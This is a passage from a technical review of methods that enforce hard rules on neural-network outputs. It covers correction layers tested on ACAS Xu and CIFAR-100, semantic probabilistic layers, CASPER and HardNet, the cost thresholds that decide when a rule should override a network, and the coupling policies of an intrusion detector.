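The middle column is solid. The layer satisfies compatible rules by construction, so the result follows from the design and needs no experiment.

The accuracy column is much weaker evidence, partly because it seems to understate ART's accuracy. Lin and colleagues report a mean of 96.1% for ART on these networks, with all 36 made safe. The 94.45% figure in their paper comes from a run without region splitting, in which about 94% of the networks became safe.

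A larger problem is that the test used each network's own answers as the correct labels. Lin and colleagues did this for 5,000 random states per network because the original training data are not public. The original networks therefore score 100% by definition, even where they break a rule. Lin and colleagues considered such labels unreliable for the 36 unsafe networks. A self-correcting network also scores 100% unless a correction changes the top label on a test point, and none did.

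Katz and colleagues found 35 networks that broke the rule that "clear of conflict" must not rank last when the intruder is distant and slow. Correcting this never requires a new top label, because "clear of conflict" can always move above another losing label. Transparency alone therefore guarantees a measured accuracy of 100% for these violations. The violations may not matter, since Katz and colleagues later judged them acceptable. The networks tend to repeat their previous advice, so an aircraft that has just been turning may be advised to turn again.

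The only other rule that Katz and colleagues found broken applies to large vertical separations. After a weak left, one network advised neither another weak left nor "clear of conflict", so a correction has to change the advice. But from the ranges they give, the rule's condition covers only about one state in 900. About five of that network's 5,000 test points would therefore fall within it, and none of them broke the rule.

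The tested networks already satisfied the rule for an intruder directly ahead, so the layer has nothing to correct there. A random test would be unlikely to reveal a violation even if there were one, because the condition covers roughly one state in 40 million. The 225,000 test points for all 45 networks together most likely include no such encounter.

A more informative test is to compare the networks with the tables they replace, which Boniol and colleagues did for five of the original networks. The networks matched the table on 92% to 99% of states where its advice is "clear of conflict", but on only 57% to 70% of states where it requires a turn. The rules cover so few states that a correction layer would leave nearly all of these mismatches in place.

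Not every disagreement between the networks and the original table is dangerous, since a weak left turn may avoid an intruding aircraft as well as a strong one. *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2018) reports that the networks performed as well as the table in simulated encounters. An accuracy of 100%, measured by treating the networks' own answers as correct, doesn't show how often the networks disagree with the table or whether those disagreements are dangerous.

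### Two cars and a hundred kinds of picture

The second experiment used a network that predicts whether two vehicles on curved paths will collide. *Formal Verification of Piece-Wise Linear Feed-Forward Neural Networks* (2017) provided the task and 500 situations, each with a margin around it. In Leino and colleagues' version, each rule requires the network to give the same answer throughout a situation's margin as at its centre. The original network satisfied 328 of the 500 rules, a network trained with ART satisfied 481, and the self-correcting network satisfied all 500. Accuracy was 99.9% for the original network, 96.8% for ART and 99.9% with the correction layer.

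With only two labels, this correction amounts to one override for each margin. The required label is the network's own answer at the centre. If that answer is wrongly "no collision", the correction spreads the mistake across the whole margin. So the rules make the network consistent, but they contain no outside knowledge about when vehicles collide. As with the aircraft, none of the test points broke a rule, so the correction could not have changed the accuracy.

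The third experiment had many violations. It used CIFAR-100, a collection of 60,000 small pictures in 100 classes, which form 20 groups of five. One group is maple, oak, palm, pine and willow trees. Leino and colleagues required the five highest-scoring labels to come from the same group, so if a network's top label is "oak", the next four have to be the other trees. In graph terms, this requires an arrow from each of the five tree labels to each of the 95 labels outside the group, 475 arrows in all.

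The original network broke this rule on about 98% of its inputs. The correction layer removed every violation, again without reducing accuracy. The network's top label determines which group the rule uses, so the correction never has to change that label. If the network labels a picture of an oak as a bus, the corrected output will still rank "bus" first, followed by four other vehicles.

This shows that the layer can repair a great many violations in a large network, which would be hard to achieve by training. The rule is also useful when a later program combines scores from several pictures of one object. But none of the three experiments measured what happens when a rule has to overturn the network's answer, which is the main question for critical cases.

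### The delay

The layer needs only the scores and the input, so its cost does not grow with the network:

| Task | Added time per input |
|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 0.26 ms |
| Collision detection | 0.58 ms |
| CIFAR-100, network with about 1 million parameters | 0.77 ms |
| CIFAR-100, network with about 24 million parameters | 0.82 ms |

These delays are small, but the aircraft networks are so fast that the layer makes them nearly eight times slower. Leino and colleagues measured the delays on a powerful graphics card, and simpler hardware on board an aircraft would probably take longer.

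In theory the search for compatible alternatives could become very slow. If rule $i$ offers $p_i$ alternatives and there are $m$ labels, the worst case grows as

$$\log(m)\prod_i p_i \;+\; m \log m$$

Ten active rules with four alternatives each give $4^{10}$ combinations, just over a million, but the layer stops at the first suitable one. In trials with randomly generated rules, adding rules or alternatives made little difference to the delay. Only the number of labels affected it noticeably.

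Leino and colleagues also tried training a network with the layer already attached, hoping it would need fewer corrections. This had no clear advantage over adding the layer after training, which is convenient for anyone correcting a network they did not train.

### Supplying the right answer instead

A correction layer is most useful when people know that an answer is wrong but can't specify the right one, whereas for ACAS Xu the table contains the right answer. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) examines a design that stores selected parts of the table next to the network. If the aircraft's state is in a stored region, the system returns the table's exact advice, and otherwise it uses the network's answer. Unlike a ban on "clear of conflict", the table's advice specifies which way to turn.

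Boniol and colleagues replace the network altogether with diagrams that take up 1.8 to 2.8 MB for each table, compared with 944 MB for the original table and about 0.5 MB for the networks. The diagrams reproduce the table's advice exactly, so there is no imitation error to correct, but they also reproduce any advice that breaks a rule. This approach is possible only because ACAS Xu started from a complete table, and no such table exists for pneumonia patients.

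The diagrams store only the final advice, but ACAS Xu also needs the scores when there are several intruders, because it combines the scores for all of them. A self-correcting network keeps the scores, but its guarantee may not hold once they are combined. Suppose, for simplicity, that a system averages the scores for two intruders. The first is directly ahead, and after correction "weak left" scores 600 and "clear of conflict" 500, as the rule requires. The second is far away, and "weak left" scores 200 and "clear of conflict" 900. The averages are 400 and 700, so the aircraft receives "clear of conflict" even though an intruder is directly ahead. To prevent this, engineers would have to apply the rule again to the combined scores.

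## Enforcing rules that link several outputs

A self-correcting network reorders the scores for a single choice, such as the advice to a pilot. Many networks produce several outputs for the same case, and some rules restrict how those outputs can be combined. A program that recommends medicines must never recommend two that are dangerous together. A network that labels a photograph with a subclass, such as "cat", should also give it the parent class, "animal". *Synthetic Neurosymbolic Task Generation with Controlled Constraint Complexity* (Buleshnyi, Zombori and Benedikt, 2026) mentions the rule that a traffic light in a street video cannot be labelled as walking towards anything.

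An output is valid if it obeys all the rules, and correct if it is the right answer. Several methods now guarantee valid outputs.

### How one repair can undo another

Suppose a network scores drug A at 0.6, drug B at 0.9 and drug C at 0.8, and a program recommends every drug that scores above 0.5. Patients must never take A and B together. They may take C only with A, because A protects them from a side effect of C.

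All three drugs score above 0.5, which breaks the rule about A and B. If the program removes A, which scores lower than B, the patient gets C without the protection of A. If the program then adds A again to obey the rule about C, the patient gets A and B together again. A program that repairs one rule at a time could repeat these two steps forever.

Together the two rules imply a third, that B and C cannot be combined, because C requires A and A excludes B. Only four of the eight combinations are valid: no drug, A alone, B alone, and A with C. With three drugs, a program can check every combination, but with 30 there are more than a billion.

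### Renormalising over the valid combinations

Ahmed, Teso and colleagues (2022), in *Semantic Probabilistic Layers for Neuro-Symbolic Learning*, replace the last layer of a network with one that gives every invalid combination a probability of zero. For an input $x$ and a combination of labels $y$, the layer computes

$$p(y \mid x) = \frac{q(y \mid x)\; c(x, y)}{Z(x)}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_{y} q(y \mid x)\; c(x, y)$$

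Here $q$ is the probability the network gives to the combination, and $c$ is 1 if the combination obeys the rules and 0 if it doesn't. Dividing by $Z$ makes the remaining probabilities add up to 1.

If we treat the three drug scores as independent probabilities, the result is:

| Recommendation | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| No drug | 0.008 | 0.057 |
| A alone | 0.012 | 0.086 |
| B alone | 0.072 | 0.514 |
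| A with C | 0.048 | 0.343 |
| The four invalid combinations | 0.860 | 0 |

With the layer, the recommendation is B alone. The new numbers are the network's probabilities given that the rules hold, whereas a self-correcting network only rearranges scores.

Listing every combination is impractical for large problems, so Ahmed and colleagues compile the rules into a circuit, a graph of additions and multiplications that outputs 1 for valid combinations and 0 for the rest. Another circuit calculates $q$ and can represent labels that tend to occur together. Each multiplication joins parts that have no labels in common. This lets a program sum over all the combinations in one pass, just as $(a+b)(c+d)$ gives the sum of four products without writing them out. If both circuits split the labels in the same way, the computation takes time at most proportional to the product of their sizes.

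The circuits can be very large. *Neuro-Symbolic Entropy Regularization* (2022) notes that real rules often contain repeated subproblems, which a circuit needs to represent only once. But the circuit for paths across a map of 12 by 12 squares still had a size of about $10^{10}$.

Ahmed and colleagues repeated the route and sushi tests that Xu and colleagues had used for the semantic loss:

| | Valid routes | Correct routes | Valid rankings | Correct rankings |
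|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 7.0% | 5.6% | 2.7% | 1.0% |
| Semantic loss | 75.2% | 28.5% | 69.8% | 15.0% |
| Semantic Probabilistic Layer | 100% | 37.6% | 100% | 20.8% |

The layer also produced more correct answers than the penalty, though most of its valid answers were still wrong.

On the 12 by 12 maps, the layer raised the share of exactly correct paths from 55.0% to 78.2%, but the share of correct individual labels fell from 97.7% to 96.3%. A network that judges each square separately can get nearly every square right and still leave a gap in the path. The layer always gives a complete path, but if it takes the wrong route, many squares are wrong.

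### Settling the labels in order

*CCN+* (Giunchiglia, Tatomir et al., 2024) uses a layer that sets the labels one at a time in a fixed order. Before the network runs, a compiler works backwards through the rules to ensure that no earlier decision can leave a later label without a permitted value.

With the order B, C, A, the layer settles B and C before it reaches A. If both were on the list, one rule would require A and the other would forbid it. The compiler therefore adds the implied rule, "never B with C", to the rules that apply before A.

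The layer can then work forwards through the outputs without getting stuck. It accepts B, which scores 0.9. B excludes A, and the implied rule excludes C, so the result is B alone. With the order A, B, C, the layer accepts A, excludes B and accepts C, which is also a valid result.

CCN+ keeps each score within an interval consistent with the rules. Its forerunner, from Giunchiglia and Lukasiewicz's *Multi-Label Classification Neural Networks with Hard Logical Constraints* (2021), handled if-then rules, such as "if a medical image shows the abdomen, but neither the middle nor the upper abdomen, it shows the lower abdomen". CCN+ accepts rules with any combination of "and", "or" and "not". Giunchiglia and colleagues tested it on 19 datasets, including one on autonomous driving, and report better results than the same networks without the rules. In *PiShield*, Stoian, Tatomir and colleagues offer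 software for adding such rules during training, when the network is in use, or both.

A program can also look for the valid answer that changes the fewest labels. In the drug example, it would remove only B, leaving A and C, whereas the Semantic Probabilistic Layer returned B alone. The rules do not determine which answer is better for the patient.

Buleshnyi and colleagues compared this kind of minimal repair, calculated by an exact solver, with correction layers that use faster approximate methods. The solver did better on their artificial tasks. On tasks with yes-or-no outputs, the most accurate model was not given the rules. It predicted the outputs one after another and learned the rules from the examples, with almost no violations. That isn't enough where a rare violation would do serious harm, but the result suggests that much of the accuracy gain from a rule layer may be available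 without one.

### Moving to the nearest allowed choice

CCN+ needs a separate yes-or-no label for each possible value of an output, so a position on a map of 900 squares needs 900 labels. *CASPER* (Konathala, Andolfi and Giunchiglia, 2026) treats such an output as one variable with many values. If the rules forbid the highest-scoring value, its layer moves the scores to a nearby point where an allowed value scores highest.

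Let $\hat{y}_j$ be the network's score for value $j$, and let $t$ be the allowed value that CASPER will put on top. Let $\mathcal{A}$ contain every other value that scores at least $\hat{y}_t - \epsilon$, where $\epsilon$ is a small margin. The new score for $t$ is

$$\tilde{z}_t = \frac{\hat{y}_t + \sum_{j \in \mathcal{A}} \hat{y}_j + |\mathcal{A}|\,\epsilon}{1 + |\mathcal{A}|}$$

The values in $\mathcal{A}$ all get $\tilde{z}_t - \epsilon$, and the rest keep their scores.

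Suppose a network classifying a shape's colour scores yellow at 0.3 and two other colours at 0.5 and 0.2, but a rule allows only yellow. With a margin of 0.01, only the colour at 0.5 is in $\mathcal{A}$. Yellow's new score is $(0.3 + 0.5 + 0.01)/2 = 0.405$, the colour at 0.5 drops to 0.395, and the third stays at 0.2. A Semantic Probabilistic Layer would give yellow a probability of 1, since the rule allows nothing else. CASPER's near tie still reflects the network's preference for another colour, but 0.405 is not the probability that the shape is yellow.

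When the rules allow several values, CASPER has to choose among them. Let $S$ be the set of allowed values and $z^t$ the nearest scores that put $t$ on top. Konathala and colleagues prove that, as the margin shrinks to zero,

$$\arg\min_{t \in S} \lVert z^t - \hat{y} \rVert^2 \;=\; \arg\max_{t \in S} \hat{y}_t$$

In words, the nearest solution always selects the most probable allowed value. The proof considers a solution that puts a less probable allowed value $t$ on top although a more probable one, $t'$, was available. Swapping their two new scores reduces the squared distance from the original scores by

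$$2\,(z^t_t - z^t_{t'})\,(\hat{y}_{t'} - \hat{y}_t)$$

Both brackets are positive, so the solution with $t$ on top was not the nearest.

In the colour example, suppose the colour at 0.2 is allowed as well as yellow. Giving it the top score would result in (0.33, 0.33, 0.34), which is further from the original scores than the solution with yellow on top. It would also raise yellow from 0.3 to 0.33 unnecessarily, since (0.3, 0.345, 0.355) would be closer to the original. CASPER's formula allows such small errors because it avoids sorting the scores, which saves time on a graphics card. The theorem covers this shortcut too, so the selected value is the same.

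For a single variable, a programmer could get the same label by removing the forbidden values and choosing the remaining value with the highest score. The formula is useful because it also produces adjusted scores and the network can be trained with it in place.

For several variables, CASPER compiles the rules backwards along an order the user chooses, as in the drug example. It then takes the most probable allowed value at each step. The complete output is valid for any network and any order, as long as the rules don't contradict each other. But taking the most probable value at each step may not give the most probable combination. Starting with drug A leads to A with C, although B alone is more probable.

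### What compiling costs

The compiler runs only once for each set of rules, but that run may be impossibly long. For $r$ rules and $n$ variables with at most $k$ values each, Konathala and colleagues bound the time by

$$O\big((r + n)\, k^{\,w + 1}\big)$$

where $w$ is the conflict width. To find it, count for each variable the earlier variables that written or implied rules could link to it, and take the largest count.

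The order can make a huge difference. For example, each of 20 yes-or-no warnings might have a rule linking it to the label "safe or unsafe". If the label comes first, each warning has one earlier neighbour, so $w$ is 1 and $k^{w+1}$ is 4. If the label comes last, it has 20 earlier neighbours, so $w$ is 20 and $k^{w+1}$ is about two million.

This is a worst case. Rules that can only require "unsafe" never conflict, so the compiler adds nothing for them even when the label comes last. But no order helps with every set of rules, because deciding whether any valid output exists is NP-complete.

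### Paths across a map

Konathala and colleagues tested CASPER on maps from the computer game Warcraft II. A network sees an image of the terrain and has to find the cheapest path from the top left corner to the bottom right, where grass costs 0.8 per square and water 9.2. A path is valid if it is connected, stays on the map and reaches the goal. The table gives the percentages of valid paths and of cheapest paths:

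| | Valid, 12 × 12 | Cheapest, 12 × 12 | Valid, 30 × 30 | Cheapest, 30 × 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 62.5 | 59.7 | 6.4 | 5.1 |
| CTSketch (approximate) | 62.8 | 60.4 | 6.1 | 5.1 |
| DeepSoftLog (approximate) | 68.3 | 65.1 | 5.8 | 4.8 |
| CCN+ | 100 | 74.2 | timed out | timed out |
| Semantic Probabilistic Layer | timed out | timed out | timed out | timed out |
| CASPER | 100 | 78.7 | 100 | 12.1 |

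The 100% follows from the design. The test also shows that CASPER can achieve it on a map of 900 squares, where the other exact methods exceeded the limit of five seconds per training example. The approximate methods, CTSketch and DeepSoftLog, did badly because in this test they used the path rule only during training, so nothing enforced it on the final output.

Speed depended partly on how the researchers wrote the rule. They described a path as a position at each step, where each position depends only on the one before it. In the natural order, this gives a conflict width of 1. The rule allows a path to visit a square twice, so the program removes any loops afterwards.

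The Semantic Probabilistic Layer's timeouts also need careful interpretation. Ahmed and colleagues had earlier run the layer on 12 by 12 maps with one label for each square, while Konathala and colleagues used a label for each possible move at each step. Ahmed and colleagues report 78.2% exactly correct paths, compared with 73.9% for CASPER. The set-ups differ too much for a direct comparison, but CASPER's advantage is clearly in speed and not necessarily in accuracy.

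Adding CASPER only after training produced minimum-cost paths 78.3% of the time on the smaller maps, almost the same as training with it. Training with CASPER and then removing it gave 57.8%, slightly worse than the plain network. Engineers can therefore add the layer to a finished network with very little loss, but if they train with it, they need to keep it afterwards.

Konathala and colleagues left out methods in which the network only estimates the cost of each square and an ordinary shortest-path program finds the route, though they call these methods a strong alternative for this task. The program always returns a valid path, so anyone who needed routes across a map would probably start with such a method.

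### Valid answers that are wrong

On the large maps, all of CASPER's paths were valid but only 12.1% were optimal. About 40% were within 10% of the optimum, so many of the others were decent routes. In other tasks, a nearly correct answer is still wrong. In one test, the network read handwritten digits and gave their total, and the rule required the digits and the total to agree. CASPER was right 95.9% of the time for two digits, 52.9% for 64 and 2.4% for 1,024. The predicted digits always added up to the stated total, but with 1,024 of them the network nearly always misread at least one.

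Sudoku shows the difference between a valid output and a correct one. Swapping all the 1s and 2s in a solved puzzle creates no duplicates in any row, column or box, so the grid still obeys the rules, but it contradicts any clue that was a 1 or a 2. Likewise, a network that misreads a clue can produce a valid grid that solves a different puzzle.

Konathala and colleagues used Sudoku puzzles with about 36 handwritten clues each. With CASPER, a neural solver got 66% of the boards right, compared with 25% for the best competing method. This figure counts correct boards, whereas the map results count valid ones. The failures may include invalid boards, because CASPER enforced the rule separately on each of the 27 rows, columns and boxes. A guarantee for each group does not necessarily hold for the whole board, since a change that repairs a row can put a duplicate in a column.

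CASPER's advantage shrank when later steps blanked out doubtful cells and passed the rest to an exact solver. The complete system solved 84.7% of the puzzles with CASPER and 81.0% with the closest competitor.

Checking outputs against a rule can also hide mistakes during training. If a network is trained on pairs of digit images labeled only with their sum, it can classify a 3 and a 5 as two 4s and still get the correct sum, 8. Researchers call it a reasoning shortcut when a network satisfies a rule without learning the concepts the rule refers to.

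### Obeying a rule by deleting the warning

A rule that links outputs can be satisfied without marking a critical case unsafe, a weakness that an override on the input doesn't have. Suppose a network gives "severe infection" a probability of 0.55 and "safe to go home" 0.9, and a rule forbids the combination to keep severely ill patients in hospital. Removing either label satisfies the rule, so the system could drop "severe infection" and still label the patient safe to go home.

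If the two probabilities are independent, a Semantic Probabilistic Layer compares $0.45 \times 0.9 = 0.405$ for "not severe, safe" with $0.55 \times 0.1 = 0.055$ for "severe, not safe". It picks the first, which removes the warning and marks the patient safe to go home. CASPER produces the same result if it assigns "safe to go home" first.

If CASPER decides "severe infection" first, it accepts that label and must then reject "safe to go home". Engineers who use an ordered method should therefore put the warnings before the labels that depend on them. With a Semantic Probabilistic Layer, a separate program can decide whether the infection is severe and supply the answer as an input that the layer cannot change. The rule then works like an override, and its protection depends on that program being right.

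### Limits on numbers

CASPER cannot handle rules about continuous quantities, such as a maximum dose. For linear limits, Goertzen, Alim and colleagues (2026), in *HardNet++*, describe an earlier method, HardNet, that corrects the outputs in a single step:

$$y_{\text{new}} = y - J^{\top}(JJ^{\top})^{-1}\, r(y)$$

Here $r(y)$ is the amount by which the outputs exceed each limit, and $J$ contains the rate at which each limited quantity changes with each output. If a network outputs doses of 7 and 5 and their total may not exceed 10, the excess is 2, and HardNet lowers the doses to 6 and 4. The formula requires the limits to be independent, so there can't be more limits than outputs.

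Curved limits have no such one-step solution in general. HardNet++ replaces them with straight-line approximations and takes repeated steps, which it shortens by adding a damping term $\varepsilon I$ to $JJ^{\top}$. With $\varepsilon = 2$, the excess in the dose example would fall from 2 to 1, then to 0.5, and so on. Goertzen and colleagues prove that the excess can become arbitrarily small under certain smoothness conditions. It may never reach zero, so engineers should aim slightly below a strict limit.

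If-then rules about numbers are harder to enforce, because the values they allow can form several separate regions. *DisjunctiveNet* (Pal and Li, 2026) corrects all the outputs together, so it doesn't need an order for correcting them. But its exact version has to consider every way of satisfying the active rules, and the number of ways grows exponentially with the number of rules.

Sometimes nobody can write the limit as a formula. Bagci, Yalcindag and colleagues (2026), in *Constraint-Aware Decision Support for Tactical Air Mission Planning*, used a HardNet layer in a network that plans simulated air strikes. A plan breaks a limit if, for example, a crewed aircraft does not return. A separate learned model estimates the risk of each plan, and the layer admits only plans that this model rates as acceptable. The estimated rate of broken limits stayed within the target of 5% in every scenario,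 while a network without constraints broke a limit in 44% of its test missions. The layer cannot guarantee the 5% rate, because it enforces the risk model's estimates, which can be wrong.

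## Deciding between the rule and the network when they disagree

With an override, the rule's output always replaces the network's when the two disagree. This can be a poor tradeoff if the rule covers many safe cases, since each miss it prevents may come with dozens of false alarms. Engineers can estimate beforehand whether the override is worthwhile, and they can also choose a coupling policy that gives the network's output more weight.

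### When an override pays

An override only changes something when the trigger is true and the network has chosen "safe". Let $q$ be the share of these cases that are truly unsafe, $c_M$ the cost of a miss and $c_F$ the cost of a false alarm. Overruling the network on such a case prevents a miss with probability $q$ and causes a false alarm with probability $1-q$. On average it pays if

$$q\,c_M > (1-q)\,c_F, \quad\text{that is, if}\quad q > \frac{c_F}{c_F + c_M}$$

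Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, derived this threshold for classifiers in general. It can be far below one half. If a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, overruling the network is the better choice once $q$ exceeds 1%, even if the network is right about nearly all of these cases.

In the earlier example with 10,000 cases, the override changes 50 labels, and six of those cases are unsafe. So $q$ is 12%, and the override is worthwhile if a miss is more than 44/6, or about 7.3, times as bad as a false alarm.

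The decision to override the network should be based only on the cases that trigger the rule but that the network marks safe. Of all 100 cases that trigger the rule, 40 are unsafe and 60 are safe, so the override would seem worthwhile if a miss were more than 1.5 times as bad as a false alarm. That threshold is too low because the network had already flagged 34 of the 40 unsafe cases. The override also becomes less worthwhile as the network improves, because there are fewer misses left to prevent. Suppose a retrained network misses only one of the 40 and still wrongly flags 16 safe cases. The override then prevents one miss and adds 44 false alarms. Its guarantee is the same as before, but it adds six times as many false alarms for each miss it prevents.

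If the 50 cases are a sample, $q$ is also uncertain. Six out of 50 gives a 95% confidence interval of about 4.5% to 24% for the true share, so the break-even point could be anywhere from 3 to 21 false alarms per miss.

### What to count as a cost

$c_F$ is the extra cost of flagging a safe case instead of passing it, and $c_M$ is the extra cost of passing an unsafe case instead of flagging it. Elkan shows how easily people get these differences wrong, using the cost table from a well-known dataset on German bank loans. In that table, refusing a good customer costs 1 and refusing a bad customer costs 0. But a bank that refuses a loan has the same cash flow whoever the customer is, so both refusals should cost the same. Likewise, a pneumonia patient in hospital occupies a bed whether or not they need it, so $c_M$ is the harm of sending home a patient who needed the bed, minus the cost of the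 bed.

Costs can also differ from case to case. In another of Elkan's examples, a bank gains 2% of each legitimate card payment it approves and loses the full amount of each fraudulent one. Refusing a payment is worth \$20 if it was fraudulent and costs \$20 in annoyance if it was legitimate. For a payment of \$100, $c_F$ is \$22 and $c_M$ is \$120, so refusing is the better choice when the probability of fraud is above about 15%. For \$10,000, the threshold is about 2%. *Misclassification cost-sensitive ensemble learning* (2020) handles this by giving every record its own threshold. A rule could do the equivalent by including the amount in its trigger, so that a weak sign of fraud overrules the network only on large payments.

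Often nobody can say how much worse a miss is than a false alarm, but you can infer roughly how people weigh the two errors from a threshold they already accept. *Suspected cancer* (2015), a guideline from England's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), tells doctors which symptoms call for an urgent referral. Its committee set the threshold at a 3% chance that the symptoms come from cancer. By the formula, this implies that a late diagnosis is at least as bad as 97/3, or about 32, unnecessary referrals. Few recommendations in the previous guideline used a threshold below 5%, which corresponds to a ratio of 19. The committee considered the financial costs and clinical harms of more referrals, and NICE uses a lower threshold for children but doesn't give a number.

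A rule that is worth applying in one place may not be in another. Elkan shows how to recalculate probabilities when only the share of unsafe cases changes. In the example, 2% of the 10,000 cases are unsafe. If another hospital or network has only 1%, the odds that an overruled case is unsafe fall by about half, and a miss must be almost 15 times as bad as a false alarm to justify the rule.

Elkan's own recommendation is to train a classifier on the data as they are and compare its probability for each case with the cost threshold, without any rules. This works only if the probabilities are right, and they were wrong for the asthma patients. The same problem affects $q$. An estimate from the hospital records would have been far too low, so developers using the formula would have rejected the asthma rule.

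### One label improves and the other gets worse

*Probabilistic Foundations for Metacognition via Hybrid-AI* (Shakarian, Simari and Bastian, 2025) studies rules that remove a network's label when a stated condition holds. Its results use a label's precision, which is the share of cases given the label that belong to that class, and its recall, which is the share of cases in the class that are given the label.

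They prove that striking out a label when a rule's condition holds raises the label's precision if and only if the label is wrong more often in those cases than it is overall. This requirement is very easy for an override to meet. In the example, the network labels 9,520 cases "safe", and 20 of those labels (0.2%) are wrong. The rule strikes out 50 of the 9,520 labels, and 12% of those 50 are wrong. This raises the precision of "safe" from 99.79% to 99.85%. Its recall can only fall, here from 96.9% to 96.5%.

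Giving the struck-out cases a new label is harder to justify. Shakarian and colleagues show that this can't raise the new label's precision if the label is right no more often for the relabelled cases than for the cases that already had it. Before the override, 180 of the 480 "unsafe" labels were right, or 37.5%. Only 12% of the relabelled cases are unsafe, so precision drops to 35.1%. Doctors or analysts who see only the flagged cases will see a slightly larger share of false alarms, although the cases the system passes are safer than before.

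Shakarian and colleagues also describe a network with more than two labels that can't distinguish between the cases in a group and gives them all the most probable label. A rule can detect that this label is often wrong in the group, but the second most probable label is wrong even more often. It may then be better to withhold the label than to replace it.

### Coupling policies in an intrusion detector

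*DEEPWEAVE* (Saad, Bardhi and colleagues, 2026) compares several policies for coupling rules with a neural network in one system. DeepWeave monitors a computer network for attacks. It can examine single packets (small units of data), flows (all the packets of one exchange between two computers), or both. A neural network estimates the probability that the traffic is benign and the probability of each kind of attack, while a set of rules checks for signs of particular attacks. For example, one rule checks for a flood of requests to open connections, many of which the sender never completes.

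A program generates these rules from labelled traffic. It looks for features that separate an attack from benign traffic, such as an unusually high packet rate, and joins up to three conditions into a rule. It then tests each rule on separate data and gives it a role:

| Role | What the rule may do | Test it must pass |
|---|---|---|
| Sufficient | Identify an attack without the network, if the policy allows this | Precision of at least 90%, and it flags at most 1.5% of benign traffic |
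| Helper | Support the network's verdict | Finds at least 35% of the attack, and flags at most 5% of benign traffic |
| Disqualifier | Block a particular verdict | Identifies a different class with a precision of at least 90%, and at most 2% false positives |

The coupling policy determines how much authority each role has. If every rule and every network verdict were a plain yes or no, the main policies would work like this:

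| Policy | When it reports an attack | Does it flag every case that a sufficient rule covers? |
|---|---|---|
| Hard Gate | The network and a rule both indicate the attack | No |
| Guarded | As in Hard Gate, but a sufficient rule also counts against "benign" | Only if the system treats a missing label as an alert |
| Safety Net | The network or a rule indicates the attack | Yes |
| Anchored | A sufficient rule applies, or the network and the helper rules agree, and no disqualifier applies | Yes, unless a disqualifier applies |
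| Deferred | The network decides if it is confident, and otherwise the rules are included | No |

Hard Gate lets the network's prediction block the rule, so it keeps the misses that an override is meant to prevent. Deferred uses the rules only when the network's two highest probabilities are close. If the network gives "benign" 0.97 and "bot" 0.02, Deferred skips the rules, so they can't correct a confident mistake like the one the pneumonia networks probably made about asthma. Deferred can correct mistakes where the top two probabilities are close, which may be most mistakes, but it can't guarantee the result for any case a rule covers.

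Anchored comes closest to the override, but a disqualifier that recognises benign traffic can cancel the alert. Engineers who want a guarantee have to remove such disqualifiers or prove that they never apply together with the critical rule. Disqualifiers that only relabel one kind of attack as another can stay, because they still leave an alert.

As built, none of DeepWeave's policies gives a strict guarantee, because the system works with probabilities. Each rule has a strength, which starts at its measured precision, capped at 0.99, and changes during training. Numerical conditions are also gradual, so a packet rate exactly at the threshold counts as half true. For example, suppose the network in a Guarded system gives "benign" 0.97 and "bot" 0.03, while one sufficient rule for bots applies fully with a strength of 0.9. If we treat the network's output and the rule as independent, "benign"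 gets $0.97 \times 0.1 = 0.097$ and "bot" gets $0.03 \times 0.9 = 0.027$. The system picks the most probable class, so it reports "benign". With a rule strength of 0.99, it would report "bot".

*A Trustworthy Industrial Fault Diagnosis Architecture* (2025) combines rules with a language model. When the two disagree, the system returns the model's diagnosis if the model's confidence is high enough and exceeds the rule's by a set margin. Otherwise it abstains. A rule can therefore prevent an answer, but the system never returns the rule's diagnosis when the model disagrees.

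At the other extreme is Fail-Safe Union, one of thirteen designs that *Hybrid AI Patterns* (Handschuh, Wiegand and Raichle, 2026) describes for combining language models with rules. Engineers rank the possible verdicts by strictness, and the system uses the strictest verdict from any source. A model can therefore make the outcome stricter but never more lenient. If a source gives no verdict, for example because a component has crashed, the system treats this as a reason for caution.

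### What medicine knows about combining two tests

*A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests* (Fanshawe, Nicholson and colleagues, 2024) lists three common ways to combine two imperfect medical tests, which resemble DeepWeave's policies. "Believe the positive" (like Safety Net) gives a positive diagnosis if either test is positive. "Believe the negative" (like Hard Gate) requires both to be positive. "Believe the extreme" (like Deferred) uses the second test only when the first is unclear.

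Suppose each of two tests catches 90% of sick patients and wrongly flags 5% of healthy ones, and that their errors are independent. Then the two simplest policies give:

| | Sick patients caught | Healthy patients flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Either test suffices | 99% | 9.75% |
| Both must agree | 81% | 0.25% |

Tests' errors are often not independent, according to *Aggregating multiple test results to improve medical decision-making*, but some limits hold even when they aren't. According to *Bayesian Estimation of Combined Accuracy for Tests with Verification Bias*, if a positive result on either test is enough, the combined false-positive rate is at most the sum of the two tests' rates, here 10%. If both tests must be positive, the share of sick patients caught is at least the sum of the shares each test catches minus one, here 80%.

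The second test prevents a miss only when it catches a patient the first one missed. If both tests miss the same 10%, accepting a positive result from either one still catches only 90%. The asthma rule would have been valuable because it came from medical knowledge, while the network's error came from the hospital records. DeepWeave's rules and its network both come from labelled traffic, so they may well miss some of the same cases.

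### What the policies cost in practice

Saad and colleagues report two measures. The false-positive rate is the share of benign traffic that the system labels as an attack. The other is macro-F1. For each class, F1 combines precision $P$ and recall $R$ as

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

and macro-F1 is the average over all classes, so that a rare attack counts as much as a common one. Here are the two measures, macro-F1 first, for different kinds of traffic and different numbers of labelled training examples per attack class:

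| | Packets, 50 | Flows, 50 | Flows, 5,000 | Packets and flows, 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network alone | 0.632 / 0.075 | 0.595 / 0.071 | 0.789 / 0.013 | 0.970 / 0.002 |
| Rules alone | 0.725 / 0.046 | 0.584 / 0.142 | 0.603 / 0.124 | 0.849 / 0.077 |
| Hard Gate | 0.823 / 0.005 | 0.838 / 0.010 | 0.916 / 0.009 | 0.969 / 0.003 |
| Guarded | 0.924 / 0.008 | 0.849 / 0.011 | 0.921 / 0.007 | 0.971 / 0.002 |
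| Anchored | 0.977 / 0.001 | 0.833 / 0.008 | 0.919 / 0.008 | 0.828 / 0.096 |
| Safety Net | 0.876 / 0.030 | 0.703 / 0.016 | 0.715 / 0.061 | 0.982 / 0.008 |
| Deferred | 0.951 / 0.007 | 0.593 / 0.074 | 0.789 / 0.020 | 0.985 / 0.005 |

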